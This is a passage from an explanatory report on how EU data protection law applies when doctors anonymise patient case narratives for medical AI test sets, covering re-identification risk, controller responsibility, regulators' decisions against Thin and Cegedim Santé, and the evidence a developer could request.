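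The percentages measure disclosure, not how many patients someone could identify. They are also uncertain because another language model checked whether each answer revealed a fact. In a sample of 350 answers, that model flagged disclosures in 40.9 per cent and human reviewers found them in 31.7 per cent. The model missed about a third of the disclosures the reviewers found. Guan and colleagues add that real hospital records are messier than published case reports, and that their test covers only English and single questions.

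MedPriv-Bench concerns chatbots that consult patients' files, but anyone writing a treatment question faces the same choice. If the right plan depends on the patient being homeless, a ClinTreatES question has to include that fact. The writer can sometimes make other details vaguer instead, as in the bus driver's case.

### How much the attacks prove

People who think the danger is exaggerated can point to the conditions in these experiments. Jiang and colleagues assumed a complete database, and Lermen and colleagues chose people who had already identified themselves. There are also few public reports of anyone identifying a real patient from de-identified clinical text.

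Hellemans and colleagues report that the University of California, San Francisco, has used Philter to de-identify more than 130 million notes from 2.75 million patients. An outside audit found no leftover identifiers in any of the 17 HIPAA categories other than dates, and estimated that shifted dates put fewer than 0.025 per cent of patients (about 690 people) at risk.

This is good evidence that software can reliably remove the listed identifiers when a hospital adapts it to its own notes and checks the results. It is weaker evidence that the notes would be safe to publish, because they were shared only with about 600 researchers at the university. The estimate also covers only the risk from dates, and leaves out patients whom a reader might recognise from their story.

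The small number of reported re-identifications is also weak evidence that the risk is low. A neighbour who recognises a patient has no reason to tell the developer, and the patient may never learn that her case is online. A stranger who identifies her using an AI agent might not report it either. The experiments are recent, and the cost of searching for a match has fallen faster than reports of misuse could appear.

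None of these experiments tested whether someone who already knows a patient could recognise them, which is the most important risk for a small set of memorable cases. A hospital could test this with little effort by showing the edited cases to ward staff who cared for the patients but did not write the narratives, and asking whom they recognise. The staff are already bound by confidentiality. They also know more than a neighbour would, so if none of them recognises a case, a neighbour probably wouldn't either.

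## Who is answerable when clinicians anonymise before transfer

Suppose someone recognises a patient in a published test set because her doctor left in too many identifying details. The patient could complain about the doctor, the hospital, the company that published the case, the website that hosts it or somebody who downloaded it. Under the GDPR, who is answerable depends on who decided why and how to carry out each operation on her data, which makes them the controller for that operation. One case can therefore have several controllers in turn, and two controllers can share a step.

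| Step | Usual controller | Who else may answer for it |
|---|---|---|
| Keeping the medical record | The hospital, or a doctor with a private practice | Nobody, in most cases |
| Choosing and editing the case | The hospital | A doctor who acts without the hospital's authority; a developer that commissioned the case |
| Sending the text to the developer | The hospital | The same doctor or developer |
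| Formatting and publishing it | The developer | The hosting website, in some circumstances |
| Running models on it | Whoever decides to run the test | A body that ordered the test for its own purposes |

The steps after the editing matter here only if the text is still personal data.

### The hospital and the doctor

If a hospital decides to supply cases and asks the neurologist to write them up, the hospital is the controller for the editing and the transfer. A neurologist it employs may not take cases from its records to supply a company just because the patients are the neurologist's own. The hospital gives the neurologist access to records for treating patients, and Article 29 of the GDPR lets people who work under a controller's authority process data only on its instructions, unless the law requires otherwise.

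A doctor who uses the records for a separate purpose becomes the controller for that use, according to the EDPB's *Guidelines 07/2020* on controllers and processors. The doctor then needs a legal basis and an Article 9 exception. The patient's explicit consent could provide both, but it would not replace the hospital's permission. The GDPR still applies if the doctor writes the case from memory, because it covers any processing by computer, including typing up the story of an identifiable patient.

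A hospital may still be liable when a doctor breaks its rules. In juris (2024), the Court of Justice held that a controller cannot avoid paying compensation merely by showing that someone under its authority caused the damage. A hospital that knows its doctors write up cases for outside projects should therefore have a procedure for approving this work.

Regulators also fine individual doctors. Enforcement Tracker, a database of GDPR fines, lists an Italian physician fined €20,000 in December 2024 for posting images of a cosmetic surgery patient on a social network without consent, and another fined €5,000 in September 2023 for unlawfully disclosing patient data. Neither entry involves a test set, but a doctor who sends a company a recognisable case is also disclosing patient data.

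A company that receives the data can be at fault along with the hospital. *No del Garante della privacy all’uso illecito dei dati di pazienti*, a news item from the Italian family doctors' federation FIMMG, describes a public health body that twice gave a company copies of patients' CT scans. Italy's data protection authority found that both the health body and the company had processed the data unlawfully. It explained that suppliers of imaging equipment may not use patients' data for their own purposes, and that health bodies need a valid legal basis before they pass health data to others.

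### Joint control without seeing the records

A developer may be responsible for the editing even if it never saw the original records. The Court of Justice took a similar view in Wirtschaftsakademie (C-210/16, 2018), which concerned a German training company that ran a Facebook page. Facebook collected data on the page's visitors and gave the company only anonymous statistics. The Court held that the company was a joint controller because it had set up the page and chosen which kinds of visitor it wanted statistics about. The EDPB cites the case in its draft guidelines on anonymisation as authority that a joint controller need not have access to the data.

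The facts of a judgment from the following month are closer to a doctor's case narratives. In Jehovan todistajat (2018), the Court held that a religious community was a joint controller with its members for the notes they took while preaching from door to door. The community had organised and encouraged the preaching. The Court did not require proof that the community had seen the notes or given written instructions about them.

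On this reasoning, a company that asks doctors to supply neurology cases for publication, with a clear diagnosis and in a set format, is probably a joint controller of the editing, because it has decided why the doctors open the records and partly how they use them. If a doctor had already written a case for teaching and the company accepted a copy, the company would answer only for what it did with the text afterwards. LenguajeNatural.AI gathered its cases directly from doctors and built tests of diagnosis and treatment from them, so it probably set the purpose. The datasheets do not record what it asked the doctors to do.

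Joint controllers can bear different degrees of responsibility, because the Court looks at how far each party was involved at each stage. Under Article 26, joint controllers must agree who does what and tell patients the essence of the agreement, but a patient may exercise her rights against any of them. Under Article 82, she can also claim full compensation from any controller involved in the unlawful processing, unless that controller proves it was in no way responsible for the damage. A contract in which the doctors promise complete anonymisation may let the company recover money from them, but it doesn't limit what the patient can claim.

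### Hosts and later users

If the cases are personal data, the company that publishes them is the controller for publication. The *Open Spanish Generative LLM Leaderboard*, somosnlp's collection on Hugging Face, lists both clinical sets under LenguajeNatural.AI's account. SomosNLP ran the donation drive but only links to the sets in that collection, so a patient who wants the page changed should write to LenguajeNatural.AI first.

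It is less clear whether Hugging Face would share responsibility. In Russmedia (December 2025), the Court of Justice held that the operator of a Romanian marketplace website was a joint controller with the person who had posted a false advertisement there offering a woman's sexual services. The operator should have identified advertisements with sensitive data before publishing them, and checked that the advertiser was the person described or had that person's explicit consent. The Court relied partly on the operator's own commercial use of the advertisements, so a dataset host could argue that its role is more neutral. If the judgment applies to dataset hosts, Hugging Face would have to screen clinical uploads.

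A patient can in any case report the page to the host, which is useful if the uploader does not reply. The EU's Digital Services Act requires hosting services to provide a way to report illegal content.

Anyone who downloads a recognisable case for their own project becomes the controller for that use. La Leaderboard ran 50 models on the clinical questions, so this would include its team. In principle, they must inform the patients under Article 14 unless this is impossible or would take disproportionate effort, which is likely if they do not know who the patients are.

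A published case can also become personal data again. According to the EDPB, if the likelihood of identification rises above an insignificant level, for example because new information has appeared, the controller becomes accountable for any processing of the data. The EDPB recommends reassessing this risk periodically. If a local newspaper reports the bus driver's fall a year after publication, everyone still using the file may have GDPR duties without knowing it.

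### A legal basis for the editing

Anonymising is itself processing, so the neurologist's editing needs a legal basis under Article 6 and an exception under Article 9, even if nobody can be identified from the resulting text. The EDPB presumes that the original basis and exception also cover the anonymisation if it is part of the same processing activity and the controller pursues the same purposes.

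For example, a hospital that studies its stroke patients under the research exception can normally rely on the same exception to anonymise the results table. But in the neurologist's case, the exception for medical care does not cover preparing a test for software, because that is not part of the patient's treatment. The hospital therefore needs the patient's explicit consent or a research exception in national law.

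Article 5 also imposes purpose limitation, which forbids a controller to use data in a way that is incompatible with the purpose for which it collected them. Genuine research is presumed compatible. For other projects, Article 6(4) lists factors to consider, including the link between the original and new purposes, the patient's relationship with the controller, the sensitivity of the data, the consequences for the patient and any safeguards.

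A patient would not expect her neurologist to use her record to test software, and the data are sensitive, so the argument that this use is compatible with the original purpose rests mainly on the safeguards. The EDPB's predecessor accepted in 2014 that anonymising data is compatible with the original purpose if the method reliably produces anonymous information. If the edited text still identifies the patient, the hospital also loses its best argument that it was allowed to edit the record for software testing.

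Anonymising data immediately and deleting the original can also help a controller that relies on legitimate interests, because it reduces the effect on the people concerned. A hospital can rarely use this argument because it has to keep the patient's record. Spanish law, for example, requires hospitals to keep records for at least five years after discharge.

### What to tell patients and what to write down

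The EDPB wants controllers to tell people clearly that their personal data will be processed to produce anonymous data that falls outside the GDPR. Even the term "de-identified" would be misleading if people could still be identified. Article 13 requires a controller that plans to use data for a new purpose to inform people beforehand. A notice on the hospital's website might be enough for future patients, but patients whose treatment ended last year are unlikely to see it. If there are only a few dozen cases, the doctor can write to or telephone those patients.

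Controllers must also record how they anonymised the data and tested the result, and keep that record. For a case narrative, the record could list each detail the doctor removed or made vaguer, the reason, and anything a second reader found. This list must stay in the hospital, because a note that the doctor had removed "school bus driver" would undo the edit if the developer received it with the text.

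Some duties continue after the transfer. If a hospital keeps a list linking "case 17" to a patient and hackers steal the list, the published case may become identifiable. The EDPB expects an organisation that suffers such an incident to work out whether it must notify the authority and the people affected. The GDPR normally gives the controller 72 hours to tell the authority about a reportable breach.

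### Thin: a code in place of a name

Two companies have argued unsuccessfully that data from doctors were already anonymous when they received them. Both cases concern The Health Improvement Network (THIN), a database of patient information from thousands of doctors in six European countries.

Italy's data protection authority fined the company Thin Srl €15,000 on 1 June 2023. Enforcement Tracker's *Thin Srl* traces the case to a family doctor's complaint and lists breaches of Articles 5, 9 and 13. Article 13 requires controllers to inform people about the use of their data, so the authority evidently regarded Thin as a controller, not just a technical service for the doctors.

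The law firm Trevisan & Cuonzo's commentary *Did I Really Anonymize That Data?* (2023) describes Thin's method. Thin replaced each patient's identity with a random code, then converted the code into a 64-character string. It reduced the date of birth to the year and put height and weight into wide bands. An independent company then tried to identify patients, and Thin discarded any data that seemed risky. The authority still found the data personal, because each patient's information remained attached to a single code.

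Trevisan & Cuonzo object that isolating a record is not the same as identifying the person. If a company knows only that a man in Milan born in 1993 had a viral infection, it does not know who he is. The firm also criticises the authority for not considering how much time and money identification would take. These objections are serious, since Recital 26 makes both time and cost relevant and the EDPB's draft accepts that an isolated record may identify nobody.

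Thin appealed, and in December 2023 a judge in Milan ordered an independent expert to examine whether the data were anonymous, according to the French authority. The judge suspended the requirements to publish the decision on the company's website and send it to professional bodies, but left the fine in place.

### Cegedim Santé: a child's treatment in a spreadsheet

The French authority, CNIL, did more to show that identification was realistic. Its *Délibération SAN-2024-013 du 5 septembre 2024* (2024) fined Cegedim Santé €800,000. About 25,000 practices and 500 health centres use the company's software to manage appointments, records and prescriptions. The company invited some of the doctors to join an "observatory", which extracted data from their patients' files for studies by the company's customers. In return, the doctors received a discount on the software and access to statistics.

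The company received each patient's year of birth, sex, occupation group, region, diagnoses, medical history, prescriptions, sick leave and test results, but no names. Encryption changed the patient's number before the data left the doctor's computer, but the new number stayed the same over time, so the company could follow a patient's visits to one doctor.

The CNIL's investigator traced the care of a 12-year-old child with a long-term illness using only a small extract of the data, Excel and the company's own list of codes. He did not discover the child's name, and the CNIL held that he did not need to, because the legal test is whether a person is identifiable. The CNIL concluded that the data were detailed enough for somebody to identify patients by reasonable means, especially by combining the data with other sources.

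The company's own tests did not persuade the CNIL. The company did not analyse the risk until October 2023, more than two years after the inspection, and it combined only the year of birth, sex and whether the patient had children. An outside assessment judged the data anonymous, but it examined a later, less detailed version and still found that some patients' records were unique. The company also pointed to its strong security, which the CNIL considered irrelevant to whether data are personal. The EDPB's newer draft is more generous on this point, since it allows a holder to consider how likely a leak is to reach somebody who could identify the people in the data.

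The CNIL also rejected Cegedim Santé's argument that it was only a processor, passing data from the doctors to its customers. It held that the company was the controller even though the doctors supplied the data. Cegedim Santé had called itself the controller in its own impact assessment. Its contracts with doctors set out which data it would collect, how and how often, and its contracts with customers limited what they could do with the data. A developer that gives doctors a template and a deadline would be making similar decisions.

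The company had neither the patients' explicit consent nor the authorisation that French law otherwise requires for such a database. It said it had believed in good faith that the data were anonymous, and argued that the rules were unclear. The CNIL replied that guidance was available and that competitors had applied for authorisation. It also found that the software automatically downloaded a patient's reimbursement history when a doctor viewed it, and fined the company for both breaches.

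Cegedim Santé stressed in *Précisions concernant la décision de sanction de la CNIL* (2024) that the CNIL's sanction decision concerned only 2,000 volunteer doctors who had signed a specific contract, and that it contradicted two earlier CNIL inspections. The CNIL did not consider itself bound by its earlier position, which predated the GDPR, and held that controllers must keep their methods under review.

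On 13 February 2026, the Conseil d'État, France's highest administrative court, rejected the appeals of Cegedim Santé and two related companies (Conseil d'État, 2026). It applied much the same test as Breyer, under which pseudonymised data are anonymous only if the risk of identification is insignificant. This largely answers the objection to the Thin decision, because the French court did not treat a unique code as enough by itself to make data personal.

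### How far the two cases resemble a small set

As with these databases, doctors supplied the data for the Spanish sets, names were removed before the company received anything, and the company then treated the result as anonymous. But the Spanish sets contain at most 124 cases, while one of the French group's databases covered 13.4 million consultations linked to 4 million patient codes. The Spanish sets also have no permanent code and do not grow as patients return to the doctor, and a doctor edited each case by hand.

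The small Spanish set is also less well protected, because anyone can download the cases, whereas Cegedim Santé gave its data to customers under contract.

The size of the fines is therefore a poor guide to what a small developer would face, but the CNIL's reasoning about evidence applies to a test set of any size. A developer that claims its cases are anonymous should have an analysis of all the details in the text, completed before publication, because checking only after a complaint would be too late.

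### What a developer may take on trust

A developer has to rely on the doctors to know what the original record contained, what the patients agreed to and whether the hospital approved. The EDPB's *Opinion 28/2024*, adopted in December 2024, addresses how far a recipient should check such things. The opinion concerns AI models, not test sets, but it covers a comparable situation, in which one company uses a model that another developed from personal data.

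The EDPB expects the company that uses the model to assess whether the developer processed personal data unlawfully, including by checking the source of the data and whether a court or authority has found a breach. The assessment should be more detailed if the use poses greater risks. The AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems that process personal data to declare that they comply with the GDPR, but the EDPB does not regard this declaration as conclusive. By the same reasoning, a datasheet's statement that a test set "complies with GDPR" would not settle the matter and would be a reason to ask further questions.

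Under the opinion, if a controller processes data unlawfully but then truly anonymises the model, the earlier breach should not affect the model's later operation, because the GDPR no longer applies. Applied to test sets, this would mean that a company could lawfully use an anonymous case even if the doctor had no legal basis for editing the record. The doctor or hospital would still answer for the editing, as would a company that commissioned the case if it was a joint controller.

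### Article 10 of the AI Act

Article 10 of the AI Act will also govern the data used to train, validate and test high-risk AI systems. Providers must have suitable practices concerning how the data were collected, where they came from and, for personal data, why they were originally collected. The data must be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, free of errors and complete for the system's intended purpose.

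These duties do not apply yet because an amendment in force since 27 July 2026 postponed them (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*). They will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in the Act, such as triage of emergency patients, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices. This amendment is separate from the GDPR changes that legislators are still negotiating.

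Article 10 binds the provider of a high-risk system, so LenguajeNatural.AI would have no duty under it merely for publishing a test set. But if a university developed a triage system and used ClinDiagnosES as evidence that it worked, the university would have to explain where the cases came from, and the test set's makers name neither the hospitals nor the countries. It would also struggle to show that 62 hand-picked cases represent the patients in an emergency department. A commercial manufacturer would first need LenguajeNatural.AI's permission, because the licence bans commercial use.

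### The evidence a careful recipient would request

A developer could ask for the following before accepting any cases. The last column compares these requests with what the Spanish sets' datasheets provide.

| Evidence | What it would settle | In the Spanish datasheets |
|---|---|---|
| The hospital's written agreement, or confirmation that the doctor runs the practice | Whether the doctor could use the records | Nothing |
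| The legal basis and Article 9 exception for the editing | Whether the editing was lawful | A general claim of GDPR compliance and a claim of consent |
| A blank consent form and the notice given to patients | What the patients agreed to | A statement that they knew the purpose |
| The ethics committee's name, decision date and reference number | Whether anyone can verify the review | A statement that the professionals ensured it |
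| The editing instructions and the number of errors a second reader found | How careful the editing was | A statement that the professionals removed personal details |
| The result of an attempt to recognise the patients, assuming open publication | Whether the cases are anonymous for the public | Nothing |
| A hospital contact who can find a patient's case | Whether withdrawal or correction is possible | Nothing |

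The developer should ask for a blank consent form because the signed ones would give it the patients' names. The hospital can keep the signed forms and confirm in writing how many patients signed. Similarly, the developer needs to know how many errors the second reader found, but not the details the doctor removed.

On this evidence, a careful recipient would not accept the Spanish cases for publication without asking further questions. The company may well have asked them and kept the answers. If so, it could add the missing information to its datasheets without naming a patient. If it never asked, the doctors may still be able to supply some of the documents, but if no risk analysis was done before March 2024, nobody can now produce one from that time.

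### The cost for small projects

Volunteers could reply that these demands would end projects like theirs. A hospital's legal department may take months to answer a request about eight cases, and an ethics committee may not know whether a test set counts as research. Doctors who are volunteering their free time may decide to spend it on something else. Large companies can afford lawyers, so strict rules could leave the testing of medical AI in Spanish to the firms that sell it.

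Differences between countries make this worse. DataTools4Heart, an EU project on reusing hospital data, reports that national authorities disagree even about how irreversible anonymisation has to be.

Some of this burden depends on how the group organises the work. If each of the eight specialties in the Spanish sets came from a different hospital, the company would need eight agreements for 62 cases. If all the doctors came from a single large hospital, it would need one agreement, one ethics decision and one consent form. The texts are short, so a second reader could check them all in an hour or two. Asking ward staff whether they recognise anyone would take longer.

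Organisers of donation drives could also do part of the work for all donors. SomosNLP's form, for example, could have asked whether the data described real people, which hospital had approved their use and whom a patient should contact. A standard consent form and a short editing guide, both reviewed by a lawyer and a clinician, would save each donor from writing their own.

Even a project with no budget can hardly do without the hospital's agreement and a check by someone other than the author, because a careless volunteer can harm a patient as much as a careless company can. If a small group cannot arrange both, it can ask its doctors to invent patients, or test models privately on the real cases under an agreement with the hospital.
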